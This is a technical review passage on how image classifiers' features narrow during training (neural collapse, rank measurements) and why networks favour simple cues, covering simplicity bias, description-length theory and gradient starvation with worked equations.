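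As training went on, the last-layer features approached a pattern with four properties. Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class $c$, $\mu$ is the overall mean, and there are $C$ equally common classes.

1. NC1, variability collapse: the variation within classes becomes negligible, so every image of a class has nearly the same feature vector.
2. NC2, evenly spaced means: the vectors $\mu_c-\mu$ approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
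3. NC3, self-duality: the classifier's weight vector for each class comes to point in the same direction as $\mu_c-\mu$, and all the weight vectors have the same length.
4. NC4, nearest class mean: the classifier chooses the class whose mean is closest to the image's feature vector.

With three classes, such as cows, horses and sheep, the class means end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the overall mean. The features of every cow photograph lie at the cow corner, and the weight vector for "cow" points from the centre towards that corner. Because a triangle is flat, the features vary in only two directions, even if the layer has 512 channels. Papyan and colleagues plotted this arrangement using measurements of three CIFAR-10 classes in a VGG network at epochs 2, 16, 65 and 350.

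The angle in NC2 follows from the fact that the centred means add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine $a$, then

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_c(\mu_c-\mu)\Big\rVert^2=C+C(C-1)\,a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

The cosine is −1/2 for three classes, an angle of 120 degrees. The angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for 1,000. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.

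NC4 needs little beyond the other properties. The squared distance from a feature vector $h$ to a class mean is

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2-2(\mu_c-\mu)^\top(h-\mu)+\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too under NC2. The nearest class is therefore the one with the largest product $(\mu_c-\mu)^\top(h-\mu)$. Under NC3, and with suitable constants $b$, that product determines the classifier's score. Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 when the final layer either minimises squared error or separates the classes by the widest margin.

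In the experiments, the variation within classes fell relative to the variation between them, and it kept falling well into the terminal phase. Accuracy on new images rose between the start of that phase and the last epoch in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median change was 0.35 percentage points. The largest exception was DenseNet on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 65.04% to 62.38%.

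These results don't show whether the channels became more correlated. Suppose every channel has the same variance. Once neural collapse is complete, a ten-class network with 512 channels has a mean squared correlation of about 0.11 between channels, or a typical correlation of about 0.33 in magnitude. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 channels, the mean squared correlation is about 0.0005, or a typical magnitude of about 0.02. Features no longer vary within a class in either network, but the larger network's channels are almost uncorrelated because its features still vary along 999 directions.

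Neural collapse can increase the number of directions. Early in training, a ten-class network might separate animals from vehicles and do little else, so that one direction holds nearly all the variance and the participation ratio is close to 1. If the network later reaches complete neural collapse, the ratio rises to 9. Papyan and colleagues found that classes tighten and spread out evenly, but they did not report the effective rank or the correlations between channels, so their measurements do not show that the number of directions falls.

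### New images and earlier layers

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, asked whether neural collapse also holds for images outside the training set. They distinguish strong test collapse, in which a new image lands on the point for its correct class, from weak test collapse, in which it lands on one of the class points but possibly the wrong one.

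The strong version cannot hold in general. Hui and colleagues define collapse as occurring for a training set of any size, if training goes on long enough. Even a network trained on ten images would then place every new image at the right point, and the best possible classifier could be derived from its features. The weak version is possible in principle, since added layers could replace the features with the network's own decision, but ordinary training would have to map a continuous range of images to a handful of points.

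The researchers trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks for 80,000 updates each on all seven datasets except CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They divided the average squared distance of the features from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. When classes are equally common, a ratio of $r$ corresponds to a within-class variance fraction of $r/(1+r)$. On the test images, the ratio did not become negligible in any setting and stayed far above its value on the training images.

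The training ratio also stayed noticeably above zero in some cases, such as VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Hui and colleagues say they used the same procedure as Papyan and colleagues, but the formulas differ. Unlike NC1, the ratio includes variation in directions that do not separate the class means, which may explain some of the disagreement.

When Hui and colleagues increased a ResNet's training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ratio fell on test images but rose on training images. They stopped each run when its training loss reached one millionth, and they expect the training ratio to reach zero for every training-set size if training continues indefinitely. At any realistic stopping point, though, measuring the ratio on training images alone could rank two networks in the wrong order.

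This objection limits what neural collapse can explain, but it does not rule out a loss of diversity on new images, since a ratio can fall from 3 to 0.5 without coming near zero. Measuring that loss would require tracking the features of a fixed set of test images throughout training.

Hui and colleagues also measured earlier layers in a small network with three hidden layers of 1,024 channels, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest, the middle one later and less, and the first one least. They call this cascading collapse and present it as a preliminary result. The order in time is also uncertain because the paper defines the ratio by comparing the features at each moment with the class means of the finished network, so the ratio also falls as the means move to their final positions. This does not affect the final difference between the layers,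 which agrees with the ConvNeXt measurements, where only the last layers of the supervised network had lost diversity.

### Low from the start, or low and then rising

Gowda and Mittal tracked rank through training, and many of their networks did not drift towards low rank. Most of their runs are regressions rather than classifiers. In each of the 4,084 artificial tasks, a network receives 64 random numbers and has to output 64 others, computed from the inputs by a fixed matrix. They recorded the lowest rank in any layer at epochs 1, 10, 50 and 100 and at intervals after that, and sorted the runs by how the stable rank changed during training.

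| Course of the stable rank | Runs | Share of runs | Runs that reached a training loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 at every measurement | 1,746 | 43% | 35% |
| Fell to 1.5 or less, then recovered | 187 | 5% | 83% |
| Low with little or no recovery, effective rank above 1.5 at the end | 1,045 | 26% | 41% |
| At most 1.05 at its lowest and at the end, effective rank at most 1.5 | 1,106 | 27% | 0.9% |

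The categories can't be used to count the networks that lost directions during training, because a run can fall into either low-rank group without ever having had a high rank. Gowda and Mittal checked the most extreme group, in which one direction dominates almost completely. They repeated part of the experiment with three random seeds, totalling 6,804 runs, and 2,846 ended up in that group. All 2,846 already had a stable rank of at most 1.05 at the first epoch, which in these tasks comes after a single update.

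These networks had few directions to begin with, so they did not undergo feature collapse. The researchers deliberately started half the runs from rank-one weights, and 54.4% of those fell into the extreme group, but so did 29.3% of the runs with ordinary starting weights. Depth made the problem more common. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made it much rarer: 8.5% of the networks with them were in the extreme group, compared with 43.6% of similar networks without them.

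The paper also covers 306 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where a low stable rank often did not prevent learning. Of 192 convolutional networks without residual connections, 18 kept a high stable rank throughout, and none of them learned the task. All 18 were 32 layers deep and used sine activation functions. Their gradients had shrunk to zero, so their features stayed varied only because training did not change them. Another 41 networks were in the extreme low-rank group and did no better than guessing. The remaining 133 had a low stable rank at some point, and their accuracies varied widely. One of them classified 90.35% of test images correctly with a stable rank below 1.2 and an effective rank above 10.

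Part of the explanation may be that the paper's formulas use the activation matrix without subtracting each channel's mean. Many convolutional networks have only non-negative features, so a stable rank close to 1 may reflect a shared offset and be a poor measure of how varied the features are.

Among the fully connected classifiers without residual connections, those that trained successfully tended to gain directions. The average training loss was 0.84 for classifiers whose stable rank recovered from a low value and 2.01 for those whose rank stayed low; guessing gives 2.30. Six ResNets finished with an effective rank between 11.6 and 14.5, a little above the 9 or 10 directions that complete neural collapse would leave. Of 48 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, only two ended with a single direction, and both had nine layers and no residual connections.

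### The rank of the weights

Yunis measured weight matrices instead of features, and found a more consistent decline. The main experiments cover a VGG network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. In all four, the largest singular values grew faster than the rest, and the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell during training. Removing the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last barely reduced the networks' performance.

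Yunis defines effective rank as the entropy of the singular-value shares, without taking the exponential, divided by the largest possible rank of the matrix. This value does not count directions, and it is hard to compare between matrices of different sizes. It still shows correctly whether a given matrix's effective rank is rising or falling, because taking the exponential would not change the order of the values.

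The rank of a layer's weights does not determine the rank of its features. If the inputs all lie on one line, the outputs will too when the weight matrix is the identity, even though the identity has full rank. A rank-one matrix computes a single number from each input, but if the channels then apply different thresholds to that number and output zero below them, their outputs can vary in many directions. The weight measurements are therefore indirect evidence about feature collapse. Three of the four networks are also not classifiers of the kind defined here.

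*Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, made the decline in rank steeper. Yunis compared four strengths for each network, from none to a hundred times the smallest non-zero value. Stronger decay produced lower ranks until the weights shrank so far that the networks stopped working. Weight decay also affected grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. In a small transformer that learned modular addition and a 12-layer network that learned to classify digits, the error on new data dropped at the same time as the rank of the weights. Without weight decay, the low-rank solution did not appear. Since rank fell as performance improved in these networks, falling rank should not by itself be treated as a sign of damage.

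Yunis also trained networks on random labels, which they can learn only by memorising each example. In a fully connected network, the weights of the middle layers ended with a clearly higher rank than with true labels. The difference was smaller in a VGG network. It also appeared in a recurrent network, although that one did not fit the random labels perfectly. Yunis suggests that true labels may lead to a lower rank because images of a real class share structure, so a few directions are enough to separate the classes.

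Yunis found this contrast in the weights of the middle layers, whereas Nam and colleagues found about ten significant features in the last hidden layer of a ResNet, whether it was trained on true or random labels. These results could both hold, because a network that memorises random labels may need many directions in its middle layers to tell individual images apart and still bring together all the images with the same label at the end. If so, the number of directions in the last layer mostly reflects the number of classes and is weak evidence of how the network reached its answers.

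### How general is the fall?

The best evidence comes from convolutional classifiers trained on balanced image sets until they make no errors. In the last layer of these networks, variation within classes shrinks first on the training images, and it shrinks much less completely on new ones. The evidence for earlier layers is one small experiment and a comparison of trained networks. Whether the total number of directions also falls depends on how many there were before. None of these studies measured that number on a fixed set of test images from the start of training to the end.

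Even among convolutional classifiers, the outcome varies with the training set-up. On the CKA-based measure from Nam and colleagues, where 0 means no features beyond those the outputs require, a VGG network trained on CIFAR-100 scored 0.66. When they added *batch normalisation*, which rescales each channel by its mean and spread over a batch of examples, the score dropped to 0.07 and accuracy rose considerably. The network then used only about 100 features, one for each class. These networks were trained with squared error, not cross-entropy, so cross-entropy cannot be the only cause of the narrowing.

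Nam and colleagues found that the scale of the target outputs had a similar effect in a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. As they made the targets smaller, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.11 and then to 0.56. All three networks classified every training digit correctly, so a network can reach zero training error and still keep many more features than it needs. The network with the most features had the lowest test accuracy, 88.3%, compared with 92.7% for the network with the fewest.

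Networks trained on more data tended to use fewer features. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the score began to fall faster once the training set reached about 1,000 images. This is consistent with Hui and colleagues' finding that variation within classes on test images decreases as the training set grows. They found the opposite on training images, but the score is meant to describe the features over all inputs, so the test images are the fairer comparison.

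Small training sets, small targets and the absence of batch normalisation therefore all weaken the narrowing, but none of these experiments shows the number of directions increasing during training. The clearest example of an increase comes from the deep, fully connected networks that Gowda and Mittal trained on CIFAR-10 without residual connections. These networks started with too few directions to do the task, and most of those that learned it gained more.

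## Which cues does a network learn when several would do?

To find out which cues a classifier uses, researchers train it on data in which two or more cues predict the label, then separate the cues in the test data. In most of these experiments the network relied on the cue that was easier to extract, and in some it ignored a harder cue that was more accurate. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*, although they disagree about what makes a cue simple.

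### Digits and vehicles

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 vertically. Each stacked image in one class combined a handwritten zero with a photo of a car, and each one in the other class combined a handwritten one with a photo of a truck. A network could learn the task from either half. GoogLeNet, one of the four convolutional networks in the study, reached 95.4% accuracy with only the vehicle photos.

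The researchers then ran a *cue-swap test*, replacing one half of each test picture with the same half of another randomly chosen picture. About half of the replacements came from the same class as the original picture, so a network that relied entirely on the replaced half would be right about 50% of the time. A network that ignored that half would be as accurate as before.

Swapping the vehicles had no effect on any of the four networks, which still ranked the two classes perfectly (a score of 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5). Swapping the digits reduced the score to between 0.50 and 0.54, and two other choices of digits and objects gave the same result. The networks' output scores hardly changed when the vehicle contradicted the digit, so pairing a zero with a truck did not make the networks less confident.

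The digits were also the more reliable cue, since they identified the class perfectly and GoogLeNet could not quite do so from the vehicles. To control both simplicity and reliability, Shah and colleagues built inputs of 50 numbers. One number is a linear cue, positive in one class and negative in the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. The other 49 are "slab" cues, in which the two classes occupy alternating bands, so five bands require four thresholds. The paper defines a cue's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from it.

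Each of these cues predicted the label perfectly, yet fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear cue alone. A network with 2,000 hidden units did so even when the data also contained 249 slab cues. With the linear cue removed, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard for them to learn.

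The networks relied on the linear cue even when it was less accurate than the slabs. In another version, a tenth of the linear cue's values carried no information, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while the slabs (now with seven bands) were still perfect. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six fully connected networks. With the best settings, the networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and about 50% when the linear cue was swapped. They scored at least 98.4% on the training examples, so they had memorised many of the cases where the linear cue was uninformative instead of learning a slab.

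The preference for the simplest cue persisted with wider networks, a second hidden layer, other optimisers and activation functions, and dropout (switching off random channels during training). An *ensemble* averages the outputs of separately trained networks, which helps when they make different mistakes. On data with a very noisy linear cue, single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten were all about 75% accurate, because every network used the same cue and misclassified the same examples. When all the cues were 5-slabs, and so equally simple, different networks learned different cues, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20%.

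*Adversarial training*, which uses inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, ought to favour the use of many cues, because an attacker would then have to alter all of them. On the digit and vehicle pictures, it raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 98% or more, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the vehicles. One column of their results gives an accuracy of about 50% after swapping the vehicles, which appears to contradict this. The column probably records swaps of the digits, because it gives the same figure for ordinary networks, which ignored the vehicles in every other test. On data with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab cues, adversarially trained networks combined several 5-slabs but no 7-slabs. When attacks were strong enough that resisting them required both kinds of cue, adversarial training failed altogether.

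Networks that had first learned to use 7-slab cues still relied on them to some extent after the researchers added a linear cue, although they also learned to use the new cue.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. After a fixed number of training steps, its weights on a linear cue are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as its weights on a 3-slab cue, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The gradient steadily changes the linear weights but is close to zero for the slab weights, which barely move from their random starting values. The proof covers only this early period, not longer training.

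Later papers used ten-class versions of the pictures. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) again found that the network relied mainly on the digits. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) tested a way of making networks use the photographs too.

### An easy cue can displace a better one

Hermann and Lampinen varied how well a cue predicted the label and how hard it was to extract. Each input was a list of 32 binary digits. The first 16 contained an easy cue, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard cue based on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two digits is 1. No weighted sum of the digits can compute XOR. They kept the hard cue's agreement with the label at 90% of examples and varied the easy cue's from 50% to 100%.

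A five-layer network was trained on 256 examples and then tested on data in which only one of the cues was informative. When the easy cue was close to useless, the network relied on the hard one. But it switched to the easy cue well before the two were equally accurate, and already preferred it when the easy cue was right 80% of the time and the hard cue 90%.

Linear probes on the last hidden layer recovered the easy cue fairly well even when it had no relation to the label. They recovered the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. The value of a single input digit from either group was still about 80% recoverable. The information needed to compute the hard cue was therefore still largely present, but the network had not combined it. It seems that the network never learned to compute the hard cue, rather than computing it and then losing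 it.

In their experiments with images, networks also favoured the easier cue. Before training, probes on the networks recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. When AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on pairs of cues that each predicted the label perfectly, both favoured the cues in the same order. Probing an untrained network may therefore forecast which cue it will favour after training, and it takes little compute.

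Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on data in which one cue predicted the label perfectly and a second did so only part of the time. Making the second cue more predictive generally did not make it easier to recover. Recovery mostly stayed at or below the level in the untrained network, and rose slightly above it only when the second cue matched the first 90% of the time. A useful but redundant cue can thus be about as hard to recover as an irrelevant one. Even so, probes could usually recover the unused visual cues better than chance.

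### Loud cues and large objects

A cue can also be easier to use because there is more of it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this kind of ease *availability* and distinguish it from predictiveness. They combined two cues in one input and multiplied one by a constant, so that it varied over a wider range. Because the cues were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use both to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on the amplified cue than the ideal classifier did.

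When both cues were 90% accurate, networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less accurate than the other. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the amplified cue. Linear models had almost no bias, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function produced it.

A calculation for very wide networks with one hidden layer gives the same contrast. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of cue $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with its accuracy. If $a_1 > a_2$, a network with ReLU activations (which output zero for negative inputs) leans towards the amplified cue when

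$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2 .$$

An accuracy of 90% corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04, so the less accurate cue would need only about 1.24 times the amplification of the other. The calculation uses a simplified approximation of the network and assumes very little variation within each class, so it predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

In images, a cue can be amplified by covering a larger area. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. The network was biased towards the larger object, even when that object's colour predicted the label less accurately. This could help explain why a classifier learns grass instead of cows, since the background usually fills more of the picture. They found some support for this in Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that place land and water birds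 on various backgrounds. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking out its colour made ResNet-18 more accurate on birds shown outside their usual habitat.

### What "simple" can mean

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses several non-equivalent notions of simplicity. The experiments above mostly concern *linear separability*, where a weighted sum and a threshold are enough to classify the examples. The output of a *low-frequency* function changes slowly as its input changes, and networks often fit such functions before more rapidly varying ones. A rule has a *short description* if a short computer program can carry it out. The length of the shortest such program is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity.

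Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, expects these measures to agree in most practical cases. They disagree on parity tasks, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. The rule for 22 input bits can be described with 22 yes-or-no choices, one for whether each bit is in the subset, plus a few words about counting. But changing any relevant bit reverses the label, and no linear classifier on the raw bits can get every input right when more than one bit matters. Parity is therefore simple by description length but complex by the other two measures, and long parities are hard for networks to learn.

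### The preferred cue can change with the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest message that would convey all the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. The message first describes a prediction rule and then supplies whatever information the rule leaves out. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, its expected length in bits is

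$$L(p) + N\,c(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule and $c(p)$ is the average cost of a label given the rule. A label to which the rule assigns a probability of one half costs one bit. This approach is known as the *minimum description length* principle.

The cost of the rule is paid once, but the cost of its errors grows with every example. A harder, more accurate cue therefore becomes the better choice when

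$$N > \frac{L_{\text{hard}}-L_{\text{easy}}}{c_{\text{easy}}-c_{\text{hard}}}.$$

Suppose a grass rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The grass rule gives the shorter total message for fewer than 2,500 photographs, and the shape rule gives the shorter one for more than 2,500.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, so Marty and colleagues estimate $L$ from how quickly a network learns. They shuffle every cue except one, train networks on larger and larger samples, and add up the extra loss on new examples before learning levels off. By this measure, a cue has a short description if a network of that kind needs few examples to learn it.

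The theory was tested on networks trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one experiment, the images also contained a colour cue that was easy to learn but less reliable, and networks switched from colour to digit shape as the training set grew. In the other, the images contained a watermark that was very predictive but required memorising a bank of patterns, and networks switched from digit shape to the watermark. As the theory predicts, the switch away from colour took less data when the colours were noisier, and the switch to the watermark took more data when the bank was larger. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The main discrepancy was that the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

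More data therefore does not always make a network favour the cue that will still work in other settings. With more images, a cow classifier might switch from relying on grass to relying on body shape, but with a still larger collection it might switch again, to the marks that particular cameras leave in images.

In Hermann and Lampinen's task, a cue that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits per label and one that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47. Over 256 examples, the better cue saves only about 65 bits, so the theory would rule it out if describing it took more than 65 extra bits. Shah and colleagues used 40,000 examples in their test with a noisy linear cue, but that cue left only a tenth of the labels undetermined, at one bit each, so ignoring the slabs added 4,000 bits in total. They did not measure whether learning a slab takes fewer bits than that, so their result neither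 confirms nor refutes the theory.

### Low frequencies in texture images

In images, frequency can also refer to the scale of visual variation. Low-frequency components are broad, smooth variations, such as shading, and high-frequency components are fine detail. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which fine detail matters most, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. They removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images and trained networks from scratch.

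With unaltered images, the networks had relied heavily on a few of the lowest components. Altering the images raised accuracy by up to 10% on images like those in training and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On the tissue samples, a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the shape of an object matters more, rose by only 0.6%.

Removing components from an image removes information, so the improvement means that the original networks used the fine detail poorly. This extends Shah and colleagues' finding, which they had shown only on artificial data, that an easy cue can reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift. Competition between cues is a plausible explanation, but removing gradual changes in brightness may also make the images easier to train on, as other kinds of normalisation do.

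The effect was not universal. For galaxies and satellite images, removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 1% but raised it on corrupted images by 3% to 7%. Among large pretrained networks, DinoV3 kept its accuracy on ground surfaces when the first few components were missing, while the accuracy of CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, fell sharply. In some tasks, low-frequency components carry information that a classifier needs, so they are not inherently shortcuts.

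### Different architectures, different preferences

Paren used parity tasks to compare transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks. An experimenter can make a parity harder by lengthening it, or less predictive by flipping some of the labels. The transformers did better with noisy labels, and the MLPs did better on long parities when they had plenty of data.

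The networks could use either of two parities. One had 8 bits and was 85% accurate, while the other had 6 to 12 bits and varied in accuracy. With 80,000 or more training examples, both architectures learned to use the more accurate parity in every combination, which fits the prediction that more data favours accuracy over ease.

When there were five easy cues, each 60% accurate, and one perfect cue, the results were less clear. With 8,000 examples, both architectures usually failed to learn the perfect cue once it had 10 or more bits. An unlimited supply of new examples helped the MLPs, but the transformers often did worse. Paren attributes such failures to slow optimisation. A transformer trained for a fixed number of steps on 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity classified only 50.6% of them correctly. Marty and colleagues' theory covers the choice between rules that a network can learn,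 but does not guarantee that training will find those rules in time.

The comparison is limited because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings. In related work, *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found that transformers beat LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, at learning some parities and majority votes from noisy inputs. The transformers failed on noisy logical functions more generally, and the paper used experiments with altered loss functions to trace this failure to their preference for simple functions.

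### Can we tell in advance which cue is simpler?

Simplicity bias explains nothing if "simple" just means "whatever the network learned". Several of these studies avoid this circularity by ranking the cues by simplicity before testing which ones the network learns, but some rankings work better than others.

Counting linear pieces correctly predicted which cue the network would learn in Shah and colleagues' artificial data. However, it predicts no preference between two linear cues, and Hermann and colleagues found a clear preference when one of them was amplified. It is also hard to apply to photographs, because nobody knows how many linear pieces are needed to recognise an object such as a cow.

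In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the ease of decoding each cue from an untrained network predicted which cue the trained network would rely on, for both images and binary data. This test requires only a probe and images with labelled cues. But it ranks cues by ease alone, so it cannot predict when a network will rely on a more accurate cue instead of an easier one.

Marty and colleagues' measure does predict that point, and it has passed the most demanding test of the three. To use it, researchers must first isolate each cue and train many networks on it. Defining simplicity by speed of learning is still somewhat circular, but the prediction is for a new situation, in which the cues appear together. The theory also assumes that the competing rules use entirely separate cues. In real photographs, many cues are partly predictive and overlap, and Marty and colleagues expect networks to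 blend them.

Other measures describe the function a network has already learned. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fits a polynomial to a network and uses the polynomial's effective degree to measure the network's complexity. This degree tracks how well the network generalises during training, but measuring it on the finished network is too late to predict which cue will dominate.

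*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) predicts that transformers will be effectively unable to learn FIRST, the function that returns the first bit of its input, when inputs are long. This is counterintuitive because FIRST is linearly separable and has a very short description. The prediction rests on a proof that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost certainly has some input for which no single-bit change alters the output. FIRST has no such input, because changing the first bit always changes the output.

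## Why does learning one cue stop the learning of others?

A network trained with cross-entropy learns little from examples it already classifies confidently. If one cue is enough to make it confident, the training signal for every other cue in those examples fades. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this loss of signal *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. Shah and colleagues observed that a network that can already sort pictures by a handwritten digit never learns to use the vehicle beside it, and gradient starvation could explain why.

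### One weight for every cue in an example

With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a network needs only one score, $f(x)$. The *margin* of an example is $m = y f(x)$, which is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. Cross-entropy then becomes the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Gradient descent moves each weight $w$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and the push from one example is

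$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \sigma(-m)\; y\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w},\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the network gives the wrong class. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. The other factor differs from weight to weight, but $\sigma(-m)$ is the same for all of them, whichever cue produced the margin. Once the grass in a cow photograph produces a margin of 5, the weights that could register the animal's shape get about 1/75 of the gradient they would have had from that photograph at the start, when the margin was 0.

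### Two cues of unequal strength

Suppose every input consists of two numbers, $3y$ and $y$. Each predicts the label perfectly, but the first cue is three times as strong. A linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has the margin $m = 3w_1 + w_2$ on every example, and under gradient descent with very small steps its weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=3\,\sigma(-m),\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=\sigma(-m).$$

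If both weights start at zero, $w_1$ is always three times $w_2$. The strong cue contributes $3w_1$ to the margin and the weak one contributes $w_2$, so the weak cue's contribution is one ninth of the strong cue's. A cue's strength counts twice because it makes the weight grow faster and also multiplies that weight in the margin.

At a total margin of 5, the stronger cue contributes 4.5 and the weaker one 0.5. If both had a strength of 1, each would contribute 2.5. Strengthening one cue therefore reduces what the model learns from the other, even though the other is as informative as before.

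A second layer makes the imbalance much larger. Let each cue pass through its own hidden unit, with an incoming weight $a_i$ and an outgoing weight $b_i$, and no activation function. The model still computes a linear function, with the product $p_i = a_ib_i$ in place of $w_i$. For a cue of strength $s_i$,

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=\sigma(-m)\,s_i b_i,\qquad \frac{db_i}{dt}=\sigma(-m)\,s_i a_i .$$

These equations keep $a_i^2-b_i^2$ constant. If the weights start out balanced, with $a_i=b_i$, they stay balanced, and

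$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=2 s_i\,\sigma(-m)\,p_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i(t)=p_i(0)\,e^{2s_iT(t)},$$

where $T(t)$ is the total of $\sigma(-m)$ accumulated up to time $t$. Each product now grows in proportion to its own size, like savings at compound interest, and the strong cue has three times the interest rate.

Both cues share the same $T$, so when the strong product grows by some factor, the weak product grows by only the cube root of that factor. Suppose both products start at 0.001. When the strong cue contributes 5 ($3p_1=5$), its product has grown 1,667-fold. The weak product has grown only 11.9-fold, so the weak cue contributes 0.012, compared with 0.56 at the same point in the one-layer model.

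Longer training barely strengthens the weak cue. Its contribution to the margin has risen only from 0.012 to 0.015 by the time the strong cue contributes 10. If the strong cue were missing from the data, $\sigma(-m)$ would stay close to 0.5 until the weak cue produced a sizeable margin, so the same model would learn the weak cue easily.

### Why depth widens the gap

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out this kind of growth for networks without activation functions, trained with squared error. Under suitable starting conditions, learning separates into independent modes, which are directions linking patterns in the input to patterns in the output. The time needed to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength. A network that starts with small weights therefore has long plateaus,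 each ending in a quick improvement as it learns another mode.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived a version for the logistic loss and any number of layers. With $N$ layers of weights, the contribution $u$ of a single cue of strength $s$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{N\,s^{2/N}\,u^{\,2-2/N}}{1+e^{u}} .$$

The exponent on $s$ shrinks as layers are added, so a cue's strength has less direct effect on the rate. But the exponent on $u$ rises from 0 with one layer to 1 with two and 4/3 with three, so a cue that is already ahead gains more from its lead. The formula applies to two cues if the total margin replaces $u$ in the denominator. With three layers and starting products of 0.001, the weak cue contributes only 0.003 to the margin when the strong one contributes 5.

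These figures depend on small starting weights. If the products in the two-layer model start at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the weak cue contributes 0.26. The figures also depend on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, a simplified model of the Muon optimiser that equalises the strength of each update across directions. In a two-layer linear network trained with squared error, gradient descent learns the components one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while the spectral method learns them all at the same speed. The paper credits this result to Vasudeva and colleagues. It also cites evidence that faster learning can make a network rely more on misleading cues, so equal speeds do not guarantee a better choice of cue.

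### A cue that appears in only some examples

A cue can also lose out because it is rare. Tachet des Combes and colleagues considered a class in which every example contains one cue and a fraction $\lambda$ also contain another. Neither cue ever appears in the other class, so each is conclusive evidence when present. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. They proved that an input containing only the rare cue then gets a probability of at most

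$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\lambda\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)} .$$

If training continues to 99.99% confidence, the bound is 72% when the rare cue appears in 10% of the examples and 52%, barely better than guessing, when it appears in 1%.

Rarity alone would hold back the rare cue much less. If the network learned the two cues separately, with a fixed output weight, and the rare one got a tenth as many updates, the rare cue would be at about 99.9% by the time the common one reached 99.99%. In the shared network, it stays at or below 72% because the examples that contain it also contain the common cue and soon have large margins.

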